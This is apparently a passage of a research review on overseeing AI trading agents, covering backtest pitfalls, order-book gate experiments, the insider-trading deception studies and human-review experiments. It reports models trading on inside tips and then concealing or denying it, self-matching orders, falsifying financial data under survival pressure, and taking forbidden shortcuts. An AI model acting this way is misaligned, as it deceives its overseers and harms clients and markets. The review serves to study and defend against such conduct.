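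Fixed constraints then reduced the size of those trades. The stripped-down version had a maximum drawdown of 4.2%, compared with 4.1% for the full system, and no version broke the portfolio's rules. Qu and Chen conclude by elimination that the constraints probably account for most of the system's risk control, but they never removed the constraints alone. The year was also unusually calm, and nobody knows whether the trades that the constraints reduced would have lost money. If the conclusion is right, it would be a strong argument for fixed controls, because it suggests that they can contain the effects of careless analysis.

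The study also compares the committee with a single model that does all the work. The committee includes a model acting as risk officer, while the single model's trades count as approved automatically. For the four models that worked reliably enough to compare, the committee's Sharpe ratio ranged from 2.31 to 3.21 and the single model's from 1.67 to 1.92, averaged over five runs each. These gaps are probably too large to be random variation between runs. However, the committee also divides up the analysis and passes it on in fixed stages, so the risk officer may not be the reason it did better.

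### What a backtest can hide

Even if repeated runs gave identical results, uncertainty about the market would remain. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the length of the test in years. For a six-month test, that is about 1.4, which makes a ratio of 1 hard to distinguish from zero. Comparing two versions over the same days is more precise, because the same market movements affect both. But a risk layer matters most in a crash, and a short test may not include one.

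Testing only a few stocks has a similar effect. Tian and colleagues tested five, all from well-known companies, and a rule that happened to suit Amazon for six months may not suit other stocks.

A language model's training data may also cover the test period. Tian and colleagues disabled their system's online tools to keep out later information, but OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in 2024, more than a year after the test period began. Its training data could easily have included articles about how Netflix or Tesla shares performed in those months. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing on a period after the model's training data ends, as Miyazaki and colleagues did. According to Qu and Chen's review, a 2025 paper called *Profit Mirage* found that most of the apparent outperformance of such agents disappeared once leaked information was removed.

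Data leakage can distort ablations as well as total returns. A reviewer that rejects some trades will look harmful if the trader model has memorized which stocks rose, and will look more effective than it is if the reviewer itself has memorized this.

Assumptions about order fills and trading costs can affect returns more than the risk layer does. In Xue's five-year test on real prices, the agent with the gate returned 13.6% under realistic conditions and 96.5% when the simulator filled orders under ideal conditions. The gate changed the return by only about six percentage points. In Qu and Chen's test, the highest cost setting turned a gain into a loss of about 75%, and they concluded that the setting was unrealistic. They also cite an audit in which only one of 19 trading studies reported an explicit model of transaction costs.

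Backtests can also give high scores to systems that fail to finish. In Qu and Chen's results, a committee of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.82, but completed only five of its 26 decisions. It kept repeating the same analysis until it ran out of space for text.

### Longer tests and live data

The agents' results were more modest in the year-long test than in the six-month ones. After costs, the agents mostly did better than cautious alternatives such as bonds, but they did not clearly beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The full Gemini committee had almost the same Sharpe ratio as the fund (2.26 versus 2.29) and less than half its drawdown (4.1% versus 8.9%). Qu and Chen attribute the difference to spreading money beyond the largest companies, which reduced returns somewhat in a rising market.

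Qu and Chen also ran six newer models for four weeks in June and July 2026 on live prices with simulated money. The models could not have known the outcome in advance, but 18 usable trading days are too few to compare returns, so Qu and Chen scored the decision process on measures such as reliability, consistency and reaction to volatility. All six models scored higher alone than in the committee. In the backtest, the committee's advantage depended partly on the scoring method. The committee scored higher overall for the four reliable models, but for only one of them when Qu and Chen kept only the measures that are comparable between the two arrangements.

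The live test also revealed a basic fault in the review step. Until July 2, the risk officer model's instructions did not include the numerical limits it was supposed to enforce, so it reviewed trades without them for 12 of the 18 days.

### Whether a model reviewer is an independent check

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The 28 language models that Li and Hai tested in the study described earlier often made mistakes on the same cases. Using a model from another company may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

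Qu and Chen had two models from different families judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the agents' trades followed from their stated analysis. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 and were within one point of each other 97% of the time. Judges can agree because they are both accurate or because they share a blind spot, so Qu and Chen also compared the scores with a person's ratings of 50 decisions. Agreement between model and person was about as close as agreement between the two models, which makes a blind spot shared only by the models less likely. But the judges were told to assess consistency and ignore profit, so their agreement is not evidence that they could spot a bad investment.

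Scores were generally low. The agents mostly traded in the direction their signals suggested, but their explanations often did not justify the amounts they traded. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could approve a trade because the reasoning is sound, even though the trade doesn't follow from it.

Reviewers that work in different ways can also be equally uninformative. Jia and colleagues compared three methods of judging company news: a language model, a list of positive and negative words, and FinBERT, a smaller model trained on financial text. Each correctly predicted the direction of the next day's price about 49% of the time. Always predicting a rise would have been right more than 51% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, a vote among the three would not have been a useful check on a trade based on the news.

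*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that false input changed the final trade far less often when the models worked in a hierarchical team than when they worked in a debating one, although other research it cites found no team structure to be inherently robust.

Developers can test a reviewer by giving it and the proposing model the same cases with planted mistakes. If each misses 20 of 100 mistakes, and 15 of those are the same, the reviewer will stop only a quarter of the mistakes the proposing model makes, even though it catches 80% when tested alone.

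## Simulated tests of whether trading agents keep the rules and report truthfully

An agent can earn a good return while breaking market rules or misreporting its actions to its manager. Investment results don't show either problem, so researchers also run agents in simulated markets and offices, where they can record every order and message and compare these records with the agent's own reports.

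### A simulated order book with and without gates

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in it for 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reasons any orders were rejected, and replied with new orders.

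In half of the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) at low cost. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. Some prompts contained only the task, and others added a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

Nandi and colleagues compared three arrangements, all with a basic limit on the agent's total position:

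- The first had no other gate.
- The second added a per-order gate, which rejects an order if it is more than twice the usual quantity at the best price, if it would place the agent's waiting orders at a third price level on one side, or if it would trade against one of the agent's own orders.
- The third kept those checks and added an aggregate cap on the agent's waiting orders on each side of the market.

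Haiku traded under all three arrangements, and Sonnet only under the first and third.

The check on the agent's own orders prevents self-matching, in which an account trades with itself. A market maker can easily do this by accident. For example, it might offer to sell at $50.10 and then, after the price rises, bid $50.10 without cancelling the old offer. The exchange matches the two orders and the account pays any fees, but ownership doesn't change. Other traders see a trade that looks like real demand. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models in finance, lists making a security appear more actively traded as an example of market manipulation.

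### What the gates stopped and what they cost

Neither model triggered a conduct alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert was a self-match. The table gives the number of sessions with a self-match and the average two-sided fills (the smaller of lots bought and lots sold).

| Model and prompt | Self-matches, no gate | Self-matches, any gate | Fills, no gate | Fills, per-order gate | Fills, with aggregate cap |
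|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 | 22.9 | – | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 | 20.4 | – | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.5 |

The zeros occur because the gates reject every order that would self-match, so they are not evidence that the models traded more carefully. Sonnet still submitted 16 self-matching orders while the gate was on, and a firm that looked only at completed trades would miss them.

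The gates also made Sonnet a less effective market maker. The aggregate condition reduced its two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.3), or about 15%. The aggregate cap contributed little to this drop, accounting for only 9 of Sonnet's 89 rejections, while the limit on price levels accounted for 63. A narrower gate that blocked only self-matches would probably have stopped the same violations with a smaller loss of fills, although Nandi and colleagues did not test one on the models. The other limits exist to prevent problems that neither model caused.

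A gate's effect on a trader depends heavily on how the trader works. Nandi and colleagues also ran conventional trading programs through the aggregate gate. The gate had almost no effect on programs that buy a large order in small pieces. A patient market maker that updated its quotes every five minutes lost 31% of its volume, but its profit did not change detectably. Halving the cap left large market makers hardly able to trade.

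The full gate also pauses accounts that cancel more than 90% of their recent orders. Market makers replace their quotes constantly, so this pause can stop legitimate business. In hour-long sessions, the average volume of a large market maker fell from 301 lots to 74, and the pause blocked about 169 orders per session. A 12-minute test would have missed most of this loss because the pause would not have had time to recur.

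### A reminder instead of a gate

Without a gate, the conduct reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches from 10 in 30 sessions to 2, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely self-matched even without the reminder. The reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots per session and had no detectable benefit.

The reminder may also have made Haiku less reliable. The simulator could not read the format of at least one reply in 45 of Haiku's 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left these sessions out of their comparisons and acknowledge that incomplete sessions may have biased the results.

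The reminder was an easy way to improve Sonnet's results, but two self-matches in 30 sessions is still too many for a rule that code can enforce completely. A firm would also have to test the wording on each model it uses, since the same sentence made the other model's results worse.

In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design manipulative trades, and it refused in all 240 rounds. A model can therefore refuse a request to manipulate a market and still self-match while doing an ordinary job. In tests with scripted strategies, rule-based surveillance missed some manipulative patterns, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence of good conduct. The study tested two models from one company, with one wording of each prompt, in a market with a single asset.

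### The insider-trading experiment of 2023

Unlike a fixed control, a person who approves a trade often relies on a summary written by the agent. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested whether an agent would report honestly on a trade it should not have made. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) covered the result in the general press and attributed the study to Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

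OpenAI's GPT-4 played Alpha, an AI investment manager at a struggling company. The market analysis it received recommended holding shares in Linear Group. Then a colleague sent a tip that Linear Group was about to announce a merger, which would sharply raise its share price. The colleague added that management would be unhappy if it discovered anyone had acted on inside information. Trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty is illegal insider trading. GPT-4 could choose whether to buy the shares, and then had to report to its manager.

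GPT-4 bought the shares and kept the tip out of its report, although it was not instructed to lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, notes that the instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading, substantially changed how often it made the trade. The pressure to perform and the risk of getting caught also made a difference.

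Early attempts to reproduce the illegal trade failed, but later work with a larger team succeeded, according to a researcher who worked on *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a Bank of Italy study of financial misconduct by language models by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues. That study examined whether models break financial rules, not whether they lie about doing so.

The manager in the experiment could not block the trade, because the report arrived after it. An approver who read a proposal beforehand could have refused it, but the agent would also have written the proposal and could have left out the tip in the same way.

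### What direct questions revealed

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the scenario with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. After the report, the manager asked directly whether the agent had known about the merger.

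One simulated test compared a single trading agent with a team of three. In the team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third decided on the trade and reported to the manager.

| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded and concealed the tip in the report | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Still concealed it when the manager asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

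Asking agents directly led to few additional admissions. In every 100 single-agent runs, about 35 agents traded on the tip, 3 of them disclosed it in the report, and about one more admitted it when asked. Among teams, asking produced about one more admission in every thousand runs. In one example, Llama 3.1's private reasoning included a plan to deny prior knowledge, and its reply to the manager attributed the purchase to market trends and technical indicators.

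Instructions also worked much less well in teams. When the scenario threatened the organisation's survival and the instructions were ethical, 80% of team runs ended with the deception still in place, compared with about 9% of single-agent runs. This is a limited warning for role pipelines, because no team member was assigned to check compliance and the experiment therefore did not test whether a risk officer role would have stopped the trade. The first agent's role also included passing on both private and public market signals, which may have made the tip look like a legitimate input.

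Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty that did not mention insider trading. This cut the share of team runs with lasting deception from 62% to 30%, and a second training method reduced it to 15%. Even at that lower rate, an approver could not rely on the reports.

### Retests on newer models

Leading commercial models no longer behave as GPT-4 did in this scenario. In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) reran the scenario for the Aithos Foundation at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The Claude and GPT models refused to trade on the tip at every temperature. DeepSeek and Qwen traded on it in about 3% to 5% of runs at a temperature of zero and in about 30% to 50% at 0.7. A firm that tested DeepSeek or Qwen at zero and deployed it at 0.7 would badly underestimate the risk.

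Aithos then rewrote details of the scenario in 36 ways and ran each version 300 times on seven models. According to *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 still refused. Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs, chance would typically move each figure by at most about six points. These retests recorded only whether the agents traded, so they do not show whether the agents would have reported the trade honestly.

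Tests of honesty in other settings still find problems in recent models, at lower rates. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 took covert actions in 2.46% of runs on average across 24 test environments, compared with 5.12% for OpenAI's earlier o3. In one test, the model took measurements with one tool and reported them to an auditor with another, so Apollo could compare the report with the reading.

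In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found higher rates in tests of hacking skill. GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden shortcut in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models would not admit it when asked afterwards. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 recent models as company agents. A majority suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect profits, while some behaved properly.

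### Whether artificial scenarios are good evidence

Shkolnikov objects that the insider-trading scenario supplies the role, the motive and the opportunity, so the model may just be continuing a story about a dishonest trader. Even the tip includes a mention of what will happen if management finds out, which hints at concealment. Shkolnikov also imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade on the information and deny doing so, without intending to deceive anyone.

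High rates of denial do not prove that an agent is being deceptive, because a random process that favours denial could produce them too. A better test is whether the false statement depends on what the model gains by it. One way to check is to compare agents that traded and deny it with agents that did not trade and falsely confess. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour did not depend on what the model gained. Other experiments, however, found that what the recipient knew affected a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

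This objection strongly undercuts claims that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. It matters much less to someone approving a trade, who receives the same false report whether or not the model had such an aim. Real trading desks also supply roles, profit targets and tips.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had observed. However, Apollo concluded that a correlation between test awareness and good behaviour in GPT-5 was not clear evidence that the model was honest because it suspected a test.

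Familiarity could also make results look worse. The four models that traded in the Aithos retest did so more often in the published scenario than in the rewritten ones. Aithos suggests that the original wording may contain subtle cues, or that the models learned to imitate the behaviour from accounts of the experiment in their training data. The refusals by GPT and Claude across all the rewrites are therefore better evidence than refusals in the original alone.

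Researchers design these scenarios to tempt a model, so the rates can't predict how often an agent will deceive its manager in ordinary work. Anthropic (2026) says its own simulations of agent misbehavior show what researchers find when they actively look for it. The experiments are better evidence that an agent's report can be fluent and consistent but false, and that a firm denial afterwards can be false too.

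### Errors in routine reports

Agents also give false reports when they have no incentive to. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) had ten language models trade cryptocurrencies with simulated money at real prices for about a week. After each round, each model received a record of its executed orders and its account, and had to report its cash, total value, holdings and number of completed orders, essentially by copying figures from that record.

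About 91% of the reports passed. DeepSeek V3.2 produced valid trading decisions 99% of the time but accurate reports only 14%. In one report it gave the correct cash and holdings but claimed two completed orders when there had been none, and in another it put the number at 1,584,655,368. More than half of all failures were replies that the program could not read. These results apply to the models as accessed through one gateway service. Tian, Ding and colleagues do not interpret the errors as deliberate.

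The agents could also make promises, such as keeping a minimum share of the account in cash. When they proposed a trade, they kept only 63% of their promises. But 94 of the 105 broken promises came in rounds where the risk gate had refused the agent's orders, so the account never reached the state the agent had described. An approver who read only the proposal would have had a wrong picture of the account, even if the agent had not planned to break the promise.

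A report on a whole strategy is much harder to check. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINCosmos*, asked agents to build and backtest a trading strategy for a simulated investor, using data they had to find themselves. The investor, played by a language model, revealed details of the strategy only when asked. It was satisfied with the work in 23% of 150 sessions. Programs then checked the data, timing and arithmetic, and every approved session failed.

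Four coding agents took part in 120 of the sessions. In 25 of these, the agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted, and in 14 of the 25 it also kept later information out of the backtest. In all 14, the delivered trades failed to reproduce the reported returns. A language model judging the critical checks would have been stricter than the investor, but would still have accepted 11% of the sessions. The simulated investor may be easier or harder to satisfy than a real one, but the failed calculations do not depend on that.

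### What to check against independent records

An approver should take facts from records the agent did not write and use the agent's report mainly to decide what to look up.

| What the agent reports | Independent record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Which orders executed, and the cash and holdings that resulted | The broker's or exchange's records |
| How many orders the gates refused, and why | The gates' own log, including orders that never reached the market |
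| The return of a backtest | A separate program's calculation from the list of trades and dated prices |
| A company's profits or other figures | The original filing or a separate data supplier |
| The reason for the trade | A complete log of the messages and data that the agent received before proposing it |
| That the strategy matches the client's request | The client's own written instructions |

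Code can make the first three comparisons automatically and hold back a proposal that does not match. The agent must not be able to edit the records. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent prepared a company's annual financial reports under a threat to its survival and had permission to edit the raw data. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed three years of losses into profits in the data files. An approver who compared the reports with those files would have found that they matched.

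The reason for a trade is the hardest item to verify. In the insider-trading scenario, Alpha's report and its answer to the manager could both be false, but a search of its incoming messages for "Linear Group" would have found the tip. Separate code could run that search for every proposed trade and send any match from an unapproved source to compliance staff before the order goes out. Staff can confirm from the log that the agent received the tip, but not that the tip caused the purchase. Rerunning the agent without the message could help settle that, but compliance staff should block the trade without waiting for the result, because the agent had inside information when it proposed the trade.

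## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

Independent records help stop a bad proposal only if the person approving it acts on them. To add anything, a human reviewer has to notice that a proposal needs a closer look, judge it better than the machine did, and be willing and able to refuse it in time. The success rates at these steps multiply, so a reviewer who notices half of the bad trades, judges 70% of those correctly and refuses 80% of the ones judged bad will stop only 28% of all bad trades.

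Reviewers can rely too much on a machine's output or too little. Relying too much, called automation bias, leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes the distinction between these errors from research on human operators. In trading, automation bias lets bad trades through. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it leads reviewers to block good trades.

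### Noticing which proposals need a closer look

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment on loan applications, found that people and an algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected it. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

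The loan evaluators did best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. When they saw the reasons, they chose better cases to overrule but did not overrule the algorithm much more often. A similar cue could help in trading, since the agents that Qu and Chen tested often gave reasons that did not justify the amounts they traded.

A more reliable machine can also make people less attentive. In an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that people were more likely to leave the work to the AI when its advice was very good (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that recruiters with the better AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

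The largest test of attention comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check built on a language model. The published totals give this breakdown:

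| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They refused six, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Having these testers review the commands that the check let through would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

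Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone with real money at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with the automated check.

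The check did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond its instructions. Anthropic does not consider the check a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. But the rate is ambiguous for the same reason as at the third gate in the earlier example. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who stops 80% of the dangerous commands and 2.2% of the harmless ones approves 97% overall, and so does one who stops 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 2.9% of the harmless ones. Because their approval rates are the same, only their responses to the planted commands distinguish these reviewers.

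The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because a plan describes a whole piece of work, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes. Still, the contrast is a reason to have a trading reviewer approve a strategy or a day's list of trades instead of hundreds of separate orders.

Many users stop approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grew with experience.

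Growing trust is only one possible reason. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked, according to the study, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They had moved from approving every action to intervening only when they saw a need, which can be reasonable if they notice the actions that require it.

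### Judging a proposal better than the machine

Loans are useful for testing judgement because each one is eventually repaid or not. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 experienced bankers at a German savings bank to assess ten past loans each, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers earned €10 for a correct recommendation on each of two randomly chosen assessments.

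After seeing the estimates, the bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation in 70% of cases. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the result is compatible with their accuracy being anywhere from about eight points lower than the AI's to about two points higher. They took about ten minutes to complete 20 assessments.

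People added more in a field experiment that Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang ran with a microlending company in China. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided with about 70 pieces of information on each applicant. The default rate was 5.2% when the AI decided alone with the same information, and 3.1% when people also saw the AI's explanations. A lower default rate can come from lending to fewer people, so it does not by itself prove better judgement. *The Power of Disagreement* is stronger evidence of better judgement, because the people in that study rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

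Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Half of them, chosen at random, received a slider for adjusting the credit limits that a model recommended. Their customers' credit risk improved overall. The improvement came entirely from private firms with no published accounts or social media presence, about which the model had little data. Where several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks, though they also gained sales.

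Experiments in radiology had similar results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. But reviewers can add to an AI's estimate without private information. *Second Opinions* studied LendingClub, a US online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human review. The reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes predicted defaults that the AI's estimate did not, apparently because the reviewers interpreted the same information differently.

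### Too much trust and too little

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues had people predict in 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, but they often relied on their own forecasts, which were usually worse. Replacing half of the algorithm's forecasts with coin tosses would lower its accuracy to 60%. Participants received feedback after every round and were paid for correct forecasts, and they rejected the algorithm less as they gained experience.

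Not all investors are averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults link their pay to a human fund manager or an algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two.

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price and then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to colleagues. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while the others became more cautious and more accurate. The experiment covered only one company's shares, and the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate if the price had risen further.

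People often move only part of the way towards a machine's advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then randomly showed them an aggressive or a conservative portfolio produced by one of two OpenAI models. About 81% changed their choices. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, typically by about half of the suggested adjustment.

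Overall, the participants' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommended portfolios did. The advice changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. A reviewer who can change the size of a trade could therefore cut an oversized proposal and still approve an oversized order.

Automation bias can be much stronger when an answer is clearly right or wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an experiment in which radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% to 45% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

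### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used an almost entirely different set of studies that used generative AI. Both use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

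| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The 2024 analysis found that AI usually helped people, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 when people were better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was.

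Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the machine. In one experiment they cite, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55% and the two together with 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In the update, the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone uses only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the update's studies and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

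The experiments also differ from trading reviews in which a person can only approve or refuse a trade. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A trading reviewer with only a veto can block a good trade but can't replace it with a bad one. Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while a trading firm may be willing to give up many small gains to avoid one ruinous loss.

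The results are a stronger argument against letting people overrule a better model on the same question than against having them check something else. The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies. In trading, the model could choose the shares while a person checks whether the profit figure is correct and whether the client's instructions allow the trade.

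### Refusing, and refusing in time

A reviewer who recognises a problem may still go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). About a third worked alone, a third received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from an AI that used both.

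The researchers told participants that relying on the second AI could lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Their pay in the experiment also depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately. A trading reviewer whose bonus depends on the desk's profits has a similar incentive to approve.

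Reviewers can also be wrong to reject a machine's decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) studied a judge's bail decisions and found that an algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve them, and that the judge was not necessarily right when overruling the algorithm.

Little of this research tests whether people can stop a machine quickly enough. The closest experiment is in *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated market could trade by hand and use trading programs, which only some groups could halt at any time. Prices strayed from the asset's value as far and as often as in markets with only manual trading. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* reports that there were also sudden crashes and surges early in the sessions, which did not occur with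 manual trading alone. The experiment measured market prices, so it does not show how many bad trades a faster halt would have prevented.

### Whether required oversight gives false security

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm. He says most research shows that people cannot reliably correct algorithms, so requiring them to do so legitimises systems that nobody is really correcting. In his view, the requirement also gives governments a false sense of security when they adopt an algorithm, and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm the algorithm causes. A trading firm could make the same mistake if it used a person's approval of each order to justify deploying an agent it would otherwise consider too risky, and then blamed that person for the loss.

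The savings bank experiment supports part of this argument. Yang and colleagues gave the bank's customers the advice on ten loans. The AI alone and the bankers working with it were each right on seven of the ten. Yet customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially on riskier loans. A further experiment linked this to emotional trust and found no evidence that people expected the advice to be better. The customers earned more by following the advice, but they would have lost money if they had trusted bad advice as much.

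The lending experiments in which people corrected an algorithm are evidence that human oversight can be useful. However, those successes depended on good information and well-chosen interventions, which a legal requirement for human review does not provide. A reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions still adds some protection, as long as the firm doesn't loosen its other controls because it believes the reviewer stops most of those actions.

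Another defence of human review is that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, discusses the link the EU's Court of Justice has drawn between human intervention and fairness in automated decisions. Someone refused a loan may have good reason to want a person to reconsider. This matters less for an order to buy shares, where review mainly serves to prevent losses and rule breaches.

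### Which remedies have support

Researchers and regulators have proposed many ways to make reviewers more careful, but the evidence for them is uneven. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other measures, that people judge a case before seeing the machine's recommendation, give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and have a manageable workload.

| Remedy | Experimental evidence | Support |
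|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the advice | Reduced over-reliance in experiments that *Trusting the Tool* cites | Fairly good, though not from trading |
| Fewer requests | Testers caught less after 50 requests, but the comparison may partly reflect who got that far | Indirect |
| Planted errors | Revealed how rarely testers noticed a dangerous command | Good for measuring attention; unknown for improving it |
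| Written reasons for every decision | None of the experiments above tested this | Untested here |
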